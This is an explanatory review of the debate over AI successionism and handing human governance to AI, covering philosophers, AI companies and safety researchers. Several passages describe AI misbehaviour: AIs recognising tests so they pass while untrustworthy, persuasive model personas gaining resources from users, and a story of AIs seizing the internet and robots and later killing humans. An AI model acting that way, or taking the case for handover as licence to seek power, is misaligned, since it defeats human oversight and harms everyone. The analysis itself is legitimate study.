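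### Would they want anything good?

In a 2023 post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares disputes an assumption successionists often make, that a great mind would have great aims. He isn't attached to the human form, and would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had their own kind of fun, even in ways he could barely understand. But he expects an AI built with anything like today's methods to produce a bleak future without any kind of fun or wonder.

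Soares thinks human curiosity, sympathy and delight in other minds came from the particular way our ancestors evolved. They lived in groups, raised helpless children and had to get along with one another. A mind with a different history could be extremely intelligent and not care about curiosity, sympathy or other minds. Intelligence would help it get what it wanted, but wouldn't make it want anything worthwhile.

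Successionists can give the same answer Barnett gave Greenblatt, that AI learns from human writing, though an AI could know our values without being committed to them. So Soares and a successionist may want the same kind of future and disagree only about whether it will happen by itself. That disagreement is about how AI training works, and a person's opinion of governments or human nature has little bearing on it.

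### Judging the result and judging the act

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion considered a kind of succession that doesn't involve maximising anything strange, in which every human is replaced with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model with a reputation for kindness. The commenter thought it would be crazy to want this, partly because such a world couldn't keep itself going. But they could imagine people one day finding a much later Claude so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that they would choose it as their descendant instead of having children.

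Suppose the later Claude is conscious, happy and able to look after itself. You could think a world of such beings would be better than ours without endorsing any particular way of reaching it. In one version, a company releases a virus that kills everyone, and copies of Claude take their place. In another, people grow old alongside AIs they love, and fewer have children each generation. Both end with the same population, but almost everyone would call the first mass murder, including Shiller, who rules out forcing replacement on anyone.

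A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can count the killing as a bad part of the result. But by this reasoning, a long and happy enough future for the successors would outweigh eight billion murders. People who find this appalling believe that individuals have rights which no amount of future happiness can cancel. They can admire the AI world and still hold that no one may create it by force.

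This makes consent very important, and present people haven't given it. Most respondents to the Blue Rose poll rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. If the transfer of power to AI were permanent, people couldn't reverse it if they changed their minds. Successionists can point out that no generation asks everyone's permission before it changes the world. Nobody voted on the Industrial Revolution, for example, but people could still regulate factories afterwards.

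Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary and that it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way you want. Both remarks count against his conclusion, because a company that built a ruling superintelligence would be choosing the future for everyone else.

A fully voluntary succession probably wouldn't end in extinction either. Suppose 99% of people chose artificial descendants, and the other 1%, about 80 million people, continued to average 2.5 children per couple. Their numbers would grow by about a quarter each generation, reaching eight billion in roughly six centuries. Humanity would disappear only if practically everybody agreed, or if someone stopped the rest from having children or took the resources they needed. The voluntary version of Shiller's proposal therefore leads most naturally to humans and AIs living side by side.

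### Successors with conditions attached

Some writers think it could be acceptable for AIs to be in charge instead of humans, but only certain AIs. In his 2018 post *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano asks which AIs would be good successors, meaning AIs we could be glad to see succeed even though they wanted different things from us.

Christiano separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether an AI can suffer or otherwise matters morally, and the second is whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. A sadist can suffer, and we shouldn't torture him, but that is no reason to put him in charge. Christiano thinks the second question matters much more for the long-term future. He also worries that people will sympathise too easily with AIs that seem human, and might give them control of the world because they are appealing.

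He suggests, in an idea resembling the golden rule, that a good successor might be an AI that would have been willing to hand control to beings like us if our positions had been reversed. He treats the subject as an unsolved problem worth studying, partly because a good successor could be a fallback if alignment proved too difficult. His position requires only doubt that we could make AI share our aims exactly, not contempt for humans.

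Scott Alexander, who later defended handover, gave his own list in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He would want successors to be conscious, to be distinct individuals, and to have something like art, philosophy and curiosity. But he would still object if they had everything on the list. To explain why, he imagined aliens coming to exterminate humanity and take the Earth, and he thought people would be entitled to fight even if the aliens had rich and happy lives.

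One of his readers argued that we have this instinct because fighting back deters future invaders, and that it could mislead us in a one-time event, when there are no future invaders to deter. Another replied that an enemy who can predict surrender has more reason to attack. The comparison favors successionists more than the real situation does, because the aliens already exist and have an interest in surviving, while humanity hasn't built its successor and so doesn't have to fight it.

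Others want AI to help humans become better at deciding. In Faggella's podcast episode *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the successor as a wiser civilisation that uses AI to think more clearly. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. They consider an artificial successor only if something such as climate change or an incurable virus pushes humanity to the brink of extinction, so their view gives nobody a reason to hasten that extinction.

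### Why a believer should want to wait

Someone who is sure that a worthy successor would be better than humanity still has a strong reason to oppose a fast, uncontrolled transition, because it might produce an unworthy one. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want a recognisably human future with people like Faggella who want a radically different one, and notes that both want to prevent obvious catastrophes. Both groups would consider a galaxy run by machines that feel nothing to be a catastrophe.

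Suppose a rushed transition has a 10% chance of producing a worthy successor, and a century of research would raise this to 60%. If the successor's civilisation would last a billion years, waiting a century shortens that by one ten-millionth. The more serious danger is that people who wait will never build a successor, perhaps because of a war or a permanent ban. With these numbers, waiting is still better unless the chance of that exceeds five sixths. Humans who wait can also hand over power later, but an unworthy successor would probably never give it back.

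The calculation would not persuade someone who would welcome any AI that ended up in control. Jezos comes close to this view in his founding tenets, where he sides with whatever captures the most free energy. The calculation is also less persuasive for Barnett, who cares a lot about people who would die during the century and thinks the AIs we are likely to get would already be fairly good.

Waiting also requires somebody to enforce it. Faggella accepts this, which is why he has called for international coordination. In *The future of AI*, Sutton prefers decentralised cooperation. That might work if most AIs were likely to be worthy. If only a few were, any impatient company could release an unworthy one before the others had finished checking theirs. So a successionist who is picky about the successor needs institutions that can hold everyone back, and has more reason than most to worry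 if they are weak.

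## Would handing power to a trusted AI solve the problem?

Supporters of handover also distrust human rule, but they want people to choose and test an AI before it takes charge. This would avoid the worst feature of an uncontrolled transition, which is that nobody chooses the AI that ends up in power. But the people choosing would belong to the same governments and companies whose failings make handover attractive.

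### Alexander's five arrangements

Scott Alexander, who in 2014 hoped for a superintelligent "Gardener" to end destructive competition, defended the idea in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He treats the state as a service provider that people need to keep the peace, settle disputes and maintain the roads. On this view, they should care mainly about how well the provider does its job, and they have little reason to insist on politicians if an AI would do it better.

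Citizens of a democracy are more like part-owners of the state than like a phone company's customers, who can switch to another company and don't expect a say in how theirs is run. Citizens help choose the state's aims and can sack its managers. An owner can hire an excellent manager without giving up the firm. So the service-provider view is a good argument for letting AI do much of the state's work, but justifying a permanent transfer of power also requires an argument that ownership doesn't matter.

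Alexander describes five arrangements that would give people very different shares of the ownership. He names the first, Kemalist AI, after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. For decades after Atatürk's death, the Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of his secular republic. It usually left politics to elected governments but overthrew some that it thought had betrayed the republic's principles. An AI in the army's place would presumably let people elect their leaders and argue about taxes, schools and foreign policy, and step in only when a government broke the basic rules. Humans would decide nearly everything except whether to change those rules. The Turkish precedent isn't very reassuring, because the army decided for itself when to intervene, and the officers who took power in 1960 hanged the prime minister they had deposed.

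Under President Claude, an AI like Anthropic's model would run the executive branch. People would presumably still elect a legislature and could choose or dismiss the president. Bentham's Bulldog thinks today's Claude isn't coherent enough for the job, but would otherwise generally expect to prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. The power to dismiss the AI matters most, but if the AI commanded the army and the police, voters would be relying on it to give up power voluntarily.

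The Parliament of Angels suggests a group of benevolent AIs that deliberate and vote. Humans might choose which AIs represent them, and the AIs would make the laws. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a more extreme version in case there are no moral facts to discover, in which an AI would act as if moral theories held seats in a parliament. The theory that we should maximize total happiness would get half the seats if half of humanity would endorse it after ideal reflection. The AI would allocate seats by estimating what people would think if they were wiser, not by their actual opinions.

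A night-watchman state is a government that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI Night Watchman would presumably enforce a few prohibitions, such as a ban on weapons that could wipe out humanity, and leave people to govern themselves in every other way. People could choose a monarchy in one country and a commune in the next, but they couldn't dismiss the AI.

Alexander calls the last arrangement "God". If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity. He suggests prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". Humans would decide whether to give that instruction, and afterwards they would decide only what the AI left to them. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this arrangement, if she understands him correctly.

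The watchman would make far fewer decisions than the god, but people would have to trust it almost as much. A watchman able to stop every government on Earth from building a rival superintelligence could also take over those governments, so its role would stay limited only if it respected the limits. In the terms of *Types of Handoff to AIs*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the watchman gets few of the decisions but nearly all of the trust. People who find the god horrifying and the watchman reasonable may be underestimating how much they would have to trust the watchman.

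### The handover in *AI 2040*

Teslo finds the most concrete account of handover in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for slowing AI down. Its subtitle is "the least bad plan we currently know of", and the project recommends the plan without predicting that it will happen. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

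Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. This would give researchers time to solve alignment, and governments time to share out AI's benefits and keep a small group from holding enormous power. When the scenario appeared in July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the authors think people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but not prevent it.

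The handover comes at the end of the scenario, when the authors hope AIs will be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems, such as what to do with the resources of space. One author has said that people should in practice mostly hand off to the AIs at this stage. He or she also conceded that making AIs this good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The scenario also sketches solutions the AIs might find, because the authors wanted to offer readers something more concrete than "let the AIs work it out".

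This plan depends on human institutions for a decade before power passes to an AI. During that time, two rival governments have to restrain their own companies, share information and keep their promises through changes of leadership. Someone who thinks governments can't do this shouldn't expect the handover to happen, while anyone who thinks they can might wonder why they should then give up power.

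Bentham's Bulldog gives speed as a possible reason to hand power to a trusted AI. Once superintelligence exists, some threats may develop faster than humans can make any decision, so even a government that handled a ten-year delay well could be useless in a ten-second crisis. But this is an argument for letting AI handle emergencies, as automatic systems already do when they shut down nuclear reactors. Most of the questions that the AIs in *AI 2040* would settle, including how to divide up space, don't need an answer in ten seconds.

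### Can anyone check a benevolent ruler?

Teslo makes three main objections to handing power to an AI: it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI is benevolent, most of humanity hasn't consented, and it is hard to see what democracy would mean if people no longer chose the world's direction.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the first objection by listing conditions that AIs should meet before they are given most critical decisions. They should be aligned, far more intelligent than people, good at philosophy, coherent, and willing to revise their values, with stable preferences that change only for good reasons. They should also have made good decisions at lower stakes, such as in running a company. After that, there should be a period in which humans still make the big decisions, but mostly in consultation with the AIs.

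Evidence that an AI is aligned could come from friendly behaviour in important situations where it had a chance to misbehave, or from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Behaviour is the weaker evidence. If half the AIs a company might build are trustworthy and always pass a certain test, and 40% of the untrustworthy ones pass it too, then an AI that passes has about a 71% chance of being trustworthy. If the untrustworthy ones pass by luck, ten passes in a row raise that chance above 99.9%. But if they pass because they can recognise a test and behave well during it, the same 40% will pass all ten, and the chance stays at about 71%.

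Letting an AI run a company is a more realistic test, but an AI that wanted power would have as much reason to behave well there as in training. Interpretability could help because researchers wouldn't have to rely on the AI's behaviour, but they would need to be able to recognise a bad motive in a mind much cleverer than their own.

The condition that AIs stay open to changing their values makes checking harder still. Bentham's Bulldog has a good reason for including it, which is to avoid locking in the moral mistakes of the twenty-first century. But then the AI that passes the test won't have the same values as the AI that rules a century later. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that its reflection led to disaster, the risk would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. An AI with fixed values would avoid this drift, but any error in those values would be permanent.

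Someone also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Alexander's condition is that "we" determine the AI's alignment "to our own satisfaction". If "we" means the safety team of a company racing its competitors, that team may be satisfied too easily.

### Consent and the vote

Most Americans reject a world run by superintelligent AI, so a handover now would go against the wishes of many people it was meant to benefit. Bentham's Bulldog has several replies to this objection.

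The boldest argument for a handover is that, on several plausible moral views, a system of government is good if it makes good decisions, and public participation is valuable only if it improves those decisions. The blogger guesses that a future under human control will be worth less than a tenth of a world run on a sensible compromise between moral theories, and that such a world would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible one. On these guesses, human control would achieve less than 1% of the value possible, and even a small chance of a successful handover would outweigh everyone losing their vote.

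Much of the missing 99% seems to consist of happy digital minds that a wiser civilisation might create in enormous numbers across space. The loss will look much smaller to someone who thinks nobody has a duty to create them. Accepting the guesses also gives people a reason to impose handover on an unwilling public, which is what Teslo fears.

A milder reply is a compromise in which humans would keep the nearby resources and stay involved in the decisions they care most about, while AIs used distant regions of space to create as much value as possible. This would meet many people's objections, since few people have plans for those regions. But it resembles the Night Watchman, because humans would keep their territory only as long as the AIs honoured the deal.

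Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint about democracy by arguing that voters already hand power to their representatives, and that handing it to wise AIs could be even better. But voters can remove representatives at the next election, and representatives have to live under the laws they pass. Voters couldn't remove a permanent ruler, and an AI may not have to live under the laws it makes.

The blogger also suggests that handover could happen without anyone abolishing democracy, if digital minds received the vote and became numerous enough to make nearly all the decisions. This would fit the liberal tradition of extending rights to those who lack them. But a company could manufacture large numbers of digital voters before an election, which was not possible when women won the vote. Whoever controlled their production could control the result unless the law limited how many could vote, and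 humans would probably have to pass that law while they were still a majority.

If consent is the problem, a handover that people could reverse would need less of it. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, suggests that the AIs might eventually hand decisions back, and recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place in the meantime. In the post's scenario, the AIs have modest aims and put off grand projects, such as expanding into space, until they understand human values better. They interview actual people about what they want, which keeps humans busy answering questions and reviewing proposals.

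A commenter replied that keeping the institutions probably wouldn't be enough, because the people in them would forget how to govern. Officials who only review plans get no practice at making them and carrying them out under pressure. The AIs would take over the hardest decisions first, and people learn good judgement by making those. Officials might keep writing sensible-sounding reviews long after they had lost the ability to govern. The better the AIs performed, the more wasteful it would seem to keep humans in practice.

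People are already giving up some skills in a similar way. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou 2026) describes a friend of the writer who had never speedrun the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The friend asked Claude to optimise a speedrun that uses software tools, and had a new world record after a couple of days of prompting. Nobody lost any authority, and letting a machine win at a game is harmless. But a finance ministry could go the same way if AI's results were so good that nobody asked whether the staff could still write a budget.

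### The dispute of November 2026

Until late November, the argument over handover took place mostly on blogs. On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that executives at other AI companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. People familiar with the company's internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it.

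These sources were anonymous, and "some employees" could mean a few dozen people or most of the company. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had attacked the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will sideline humans, told Axios on the record that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles. He added that people who hold it don't always think it is good. So some of the employees may have been predicting a handover without wanting one.

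According to Mills, supporters compare AI to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and regulators can take the cars off the road. The analogy therefore supports letting AI do dangerous work under human authority, but gives little reason to give up that authority.

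Mills also collected public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading scientific research and giving orders to humans. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from the same year, described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to their judgement of what makes sense to reward in humans, which might derive from human values. He also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed to his many statements in favour of human control and said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

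An old Anthropic slide, made public through litigation, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 presentation about Anthropic's safety policy and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. AI safety researchers use "in a box" to mean cut off from the outside world, so the slide describes an AI that rules while confined. It would be unwise to infer a plan for government from the slide.

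Amodei answered the same day in a statement quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026). He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said a constant theme of his essays was that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views on automating particular tasks. He thinks giving AI more freedom to drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job losses or AI's ability to build more powerful AI by itself.

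Designing a drug is clearly a task, and deciding whether a country goes to war is clearly government. The economy in *Machines of Loving Grace* is much harder to classify. Deciding who deserves what is a large part of politics, so an AI that did it for everyone would be governing even if its job were called "allocation". Whether it had taken over would depend on whether people had set its aims and could overrule it. Many tasks can also add up to government, as they would if an AI drafted every law and a minister signed them all without reading them.

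Lovely gave the distinction less weight than its author might have hoped. He argued that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with racing to build machines that replace people, because nobody voted for that project and nobody would. This objection would apply to every leading AI company, including those whose executives had criticised Anthropic.

On 5 December Williams wrote that he didn't believe the denial. He thinks Amodei's writing, together with much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, makes it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover. The passage about distributing resources gives this inference some support, but Amodei offered it as one possibility, and his colleagues' statements are mainly evidence of their own views. Mowshowitz, who also opposes handover, found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Amodei's stated position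 is therefore fairly clear, and the claim that he privately holds a different one remains an inference.

### What the other companies said

Reflecting on the approach of superintelligence after Anthropic's AI made a breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Jan Leike, who disputed Ball's claim of a silent consensus, also disavowed handover. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, so his statement is some evidence that handover is not Anthropic's settled view, though it is only one person's statement.

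Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that he wanted people to have agency over the future. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, jointly declared that "people must remain in control of the future". This clearly rejects AI rule, but "people" could mean eight billion voters or the board of one company, and the difference matters to anyone who fears a human takeover. The statement also includes no method for keeping people in control.

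Amodei complained about this, accusing rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He had a point, since the companies are all trying to build more capable and more independent systems. Everyone involved also had a commercial interest. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their initial price on the day of the dispute.

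A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as roon wrote more frankly about the pressure on all of them. According to roon, it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but for decades the organisations that bet on the machines have done best, and they end up hastening handover whatever their original goals. If this is right, a company could sincerely reject handover and still bring it about gradually through a series of useful decisions.

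Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worries about this kind of handoff inside AI companies. According to Mowshowitz, it wants the government to quickly learn much more about the situation through reports on how much of the relevant work the companies have automated. In AI research, that work is a loop of proposing an experiment, running it, judging the results and deciding what to change in the next model. If AI does only one step, people can check its work at the next, but if it does every step, they may be trusting it to design its successor without ever having decided to.

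Whether a company is handing control to AI matters more than whether an executive says he supports it. Kokotajlo expects that anyone with a plan for managing advanced AI will be asked how it deals with handoff, and he wants decision-makers to keep track of whether and when they are handing off. A company that reported its automation every month could at least notice a handoff, but it would still need another way to decide when to stop.

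### Does anyone have a better plan?

In *Being Against Handoverism*, published on 4 December, Mowshowitz challenged everyone who had spent the previous weeks rejecting handover. He says the alternatives people offer are either worse or too unstable to last, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He describes most AI companies' approach as "The Plan is No Plan." He thinks they know that people don't want handover, have nothing better, and talk about democracy in the hope that somebody, perhaps the AIs, will work something out.

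Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, offers the most technical alternative: people would use AI to monitor and control other AIs. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. He admits that on the present course people would fail at this and quickly lose control. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but points out that success would require limiting the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce a limit. If the aligned AIs are the only thing holding back the others, people also depend on them completely, so Barak's plan may require as much trust as Alexander's Night Watchman.

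Amodei proposes ways to limit the rate of progress, including a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that his November essay also listed steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Such measures could make Barak's plan more likely to work, but they only postpone Mowshowitz's question of who is in charge once superintelligence exists. *AI 2040* postpones the question for a decade and then answers it by handing power to AI.

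*Liberalism Forever* (2026) answers the question of who should be in charge by defending markets and democracy in the far future. It argues that the usual reasons for both institutions will still hold after transformative AI arrives, and that some will get stronger. Markets would still gather information that no planner has, and democracies could still correct their errors and let people with different values live together. The need to correct errors is a strong argument against Alexander's last arrangement, in which nobody could correct the AI. Dean Ball's proposed balance of power is a similar answer.

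These arguments show that liberal institutions would still be worth having. Mowshowitz objects that they wouldn't last, and gradual disempowerment is one way they could fail. A liberal could reply that rights have always depended on the restraint of people with guns, and that many democracies have kept their armies out of politics for generations. But those armies are made up of citizens who have families and would have to live under any dictatorship they created.

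Supporters of handover can't defend it just by pointing out that every other plan is unstable, because handover has a stability problem too. Unless one AI governs the whole world, different countries might hand over to different AIs, which would then compete as their makers did. The LessWrong post on civilisational handoff suggests that aligned AIs would be frightened by the speed of progress and might slow it down, because they could negotiate better than humans and perhaps inspect one another's code to check that promises were sincere. A commenter objected that developers grow today's AIs through training, and that an AI can't read its own workings, just as a person can't read their own neurons.

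The remaining option, which Mowshowitz considers the least doomed, is not to build superintelligence. This would make handover unnecessary, and it is the only proposal that doesn't require people to trust a mind they can't check. But people would have to trust one another for a very long time. If an international ban had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and less than a 1% chance of lasting a hundred. Cutting the yearly risk to 1% would raise the chance of lasting a hundred years to 37%.

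With numbers like these, a permanent ban looks as unstable as the plans Mowshowitz rejects, which may be why *AI 2040* aims for a delay. But a temporary ban can still be worth having. People who got through the first ten years could decide whether to renew it, and they would know much more than anyone does now about whether an AI can be checked.

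## How have AI safety researchers responded?

Most replies to successionism and handover have argued about whether AI rule would be good or safe. In October 2025, Jan Kulveit, lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, instead examined why people come to like the idea of AI replacing humanity. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* leaves aside whether they are right.

### A comforting idea

Memetics studies how ideas spread, by analogy with genes. An idea may catch on because it is useful, because it comes with an instruction to convert others, or because it relieves some tension in people's minds, which is the reason Kulveit focuses on.

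He starts with the people who build AI. Most of them know the basic argument for worrying about it, that humans would struggle to control minds far more powerful than their own. They also spend their careers helping to create such minds, and hardly anyone wants to be a bad person. This conflict can cause cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding clashing beliefs.

People outside the industry have reasons for discomfort too. It is sad that machines may outdo humans at everything they are proud of, and frightening that everyone might die. People also dislike being on the losing side of history. And after a few centuries of growing prosperity, they have come to see technological progress as good, which is hard to reconcile with a technology that might kill them.

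Stories that ease the discomfort can arise without anyone inventing them on purpose. People remix ideas they have already heard, and most of the combinations don't spread, but people repeat the ones that make them feel better. Kulveit thinks a successful story would let people believe that working on AI makes them heroes, that they are on the right side of history, and that the future will be good.

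Under successionism, AIs are our rightful heirs, so the engineers who build them are something like parents, and losing control of them is no longer a failure. The view draws on existing ideas, including complaints about human cruelty, guilt over the environment, and campaigns against racism, which make "speciesism" sound like a serious charge. Kulveit also sees a resemblance to the Italian Futurists, who celebrated speed and power, and points out that Andreessen's manifesto paraphrases one of their founders, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. The manifesto is an odd example of successionism, since Andreessen wants humans to stay in charge.

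Chatbots can now also spread these ideas. Personas that claim to be conscious can win users' sympathy and loyalty, while companies want their models to seem harmless and content. Kulveit thought models such as Claude Opus 4 had ended up in between, treating succession as possible in theory while emphasising the protection of humans. He said the overall effect was unclear.

His list of discomforts doesn't include distrust of governments. He mentions a low opinion of humanity only among the raw materials, as something that makes our replacement seem less tragic. If he is right, some successionists who complain about human failings do so to feel better about an outcome they already expected, and better governments wouldn't change their minds.

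### Testing the explanation

Kulveit expects the discomfort to grow as AGI gets nearer and to be strongest among people who build it or know those who do. Lanier's stories about AI researchers at dinner parties fit this prediction. But people who admire machines may also be more likely to take jobs building them.

Surveying engineers before they join AI companies and again two years later could separate these possibilities. If 10% welcomed succession both times, the job probably wasn't changing many minds. If the figure rose from 2% to 10% but stayed at 2% among similar engineers who worked elsewhere, something about the job would be changing minds.

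That effect might come from thinking harder about AI rather than from a need for comfort, so an experiment would help too. Researchers could ask AI engineers to read about the danger and then rate several arguments for succession. Half would first write about how their own work makes AI safer, which should ease their discomfort in another way. If Kulveit is right, that half should find the arguments less attractive than the other half does.

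The explanation fits earlier cases less well. Moravec welcomed mechanical successors in 1988 and the young Yudkowsky welcomed superintelligence in 1996, when few people feared either. One reader of Kulveit's post suspected that most successionists had never felt the fear or sadness he describes, because they had always assumed that progress was good.

The explanation also has to account for people who relieve the tension differently, or not at all. Kulveit says successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve it. Other people tell themselves that the good guys should build AGI first, that safety researchers need to be close to the work, or that the risk is small. Tao Lin, the Anthropic researcher who agreed that people should be angry with him, seems to have found no relief. Unless the explanation predicts who will end up in which group, it is compatible with almost any pattern of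 beliefs.

Even strong evidence for the explanation wouldn't show that successionism is false, but it could make expert opinion less persuasive. If AI researchers would come to like succession whether or not it was a good idea, then support from some eminent ones is not evidence of its merits. Shiller's argument for replacing humans would be as strong as before, because readers can check its steps without trusting him.

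Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, and an appendix to his post gives some reasons. He says successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might be good one day, then act as if they had shown that the kind we are likely to get is good. He also warns against mistaking persuasiveness for wisdom. Some personas of ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though few people would want that model to run the future. An AI that convinces people to hand over control may likewise be persuasive without being fit to rule.

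### A new weapon?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, agreed that people underrate the forces Kulveit describes but thought the post was a small step backwards. He considered it bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He would have preferred a neutral account of how ideologies spread, then a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an explanation of its appeal.

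Ngo also pointed out that someone could write a very similar post about AI safety. The belief that AI may kill everyone gives people a heroic role and the thrill of knowing something others don't. Extreme pessimism can be restful, because more bad news hardly changes anything. Accelerationists had long called their opponents neurotic, and Ngo saw Kulveit's post as a more sophisticated attack in the same dispute.

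Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the belief in doom and had made notes for a post on it. He conceded that he could have used several ideologies as examples, but said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of the ideology. This somewhat supports Ngo's objection, because a technique that weakens true and false beliefs alike can help someone win an argument without showing who is right.

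Other readers thought the danger justified the post. One argued that people in the AI industry who openly want to replace humanity threaten everyone, so it is worth knowing how someone comes to want this. Another turned Kulveit's counter-arguments into slogans, then remembered Ngo's objection and felt bad about supplying ammunition.

### What should people call it?

Critics of the preference also disagree about what to call it. Häggström and Samuel both use the term "AI successionism". Samuel's definition, quoted by Torres, says successionists think AI is our rightful heir and that it would be wrong to suppress AI or even align it with human values. They would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. This definition excludes most supporters of handover, who want an aligned AI and expect humans to survive.

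Torres thinks the word understates the problem because it leaves out people who want to become digital beings themselves. Sam Altman, for example, has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and has signed up with a company to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Dario Amodei has written that digital copies of human minds might one day "help humanity transcend its physical limitations".

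Neither remark expresses a wish for ordinary humans to disappear, and Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say such a thing in public. Even if Torres is right that enhanced beings would soon get rid of everyone else, that doesn't show what Altman and Amodei want. By Torres's reasoning, anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could accuse every AI developer of favouring extinction, including those trying to prevent it.

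But Torres is right that a narrow term could distort research. A poll that asked only about independent AIs would miss people who would be content for ordinary humans to die out once a minority had uploaded their minds. A better poll would ask separately who should inherit the future and what should happen to everyone else.

### When the wish becomes a danger

Some researchers study this preference as a possible cause of catastrophe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, individuals or an AI. It illustrates each possibility with a story, mainly to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone.

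In the story about individuals, AI companies sell realistic simulations of the world. Some customers use them to commit atrocities without consequences and compete on online leaderboards for the most shocking ones. Jokes about destroying humanity and sincere wishes to do it both become common. Some people want revenge for past genocides or the destruction of nature, some want to end human suffering, and some want the ultimate feeling of power. Others want a "fresh start" in which AI without human flaws replaces humans. Small groups rehearse an attack in the simulations until the plan has no weaknesses left, then carry it out.

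Few successionists want to kill everyone. Shiller rules out killing. Critch and Tsimerman cite the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as an early group that called for extinction, but it asks people only to stop having children. However, if AI made individuals powerful enough, a very small number of people could kill everyone. If one person in ten million were prepared to try, that would be about 800 people worldwide.

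Two of the other stories may be more relevant to the people in this debate. In one, employees of robotics companies come to see their governments as corrupt and ineffective "legacy authorities". Those who still trust the government quit or give in, so the companies' staff become steadily more hostile to it. Fighting breaks out, and one company releases deadly pathogens, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine. The employees are dangerous because they have contempt for government and because robots have made their employers self-sufficient, though nobody in the story wants AI to replace humanity.

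In the story about AI, two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, then announce that they are in control. Somewhere between a few per cent and half of humanity accepts them as the new government, mostly to side with a rising power. These people help the AIs win a war against everyone else. The survivors live pleasantly until the AIs no longer need a human economy and use the survivors as raw material.

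Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and a story can make an unlikely event seem likely. But their last story shows how resignation could matter even among people who want a different future. Someone who already considers AI rule inevitable and fairly comfortable has less reason to resist, and if people are divided over whether to resist, an AI might defeat them when it otherwise couldn't.

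Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave remedies out of their taxonomy. They point out that preventing omnicide requires somebody to have the power to prevent it, and they don't try to settle who that should be. Institutional pessimists distrust every available answer to that question.

### Giving up without a takeover

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that humans could also lose control without any AI gaining it. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Influence over things is of little use to people who can't get what they want from it, just as a farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook.

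On this account, control has four requirements. People need to be able to choose goals and change them later. They need a working cycle of observing the world, deciding what to do and acting. They need enough power and flexibility to deal with obstacles. And anyone or anything working for them needs goals that fit theirs well enough.

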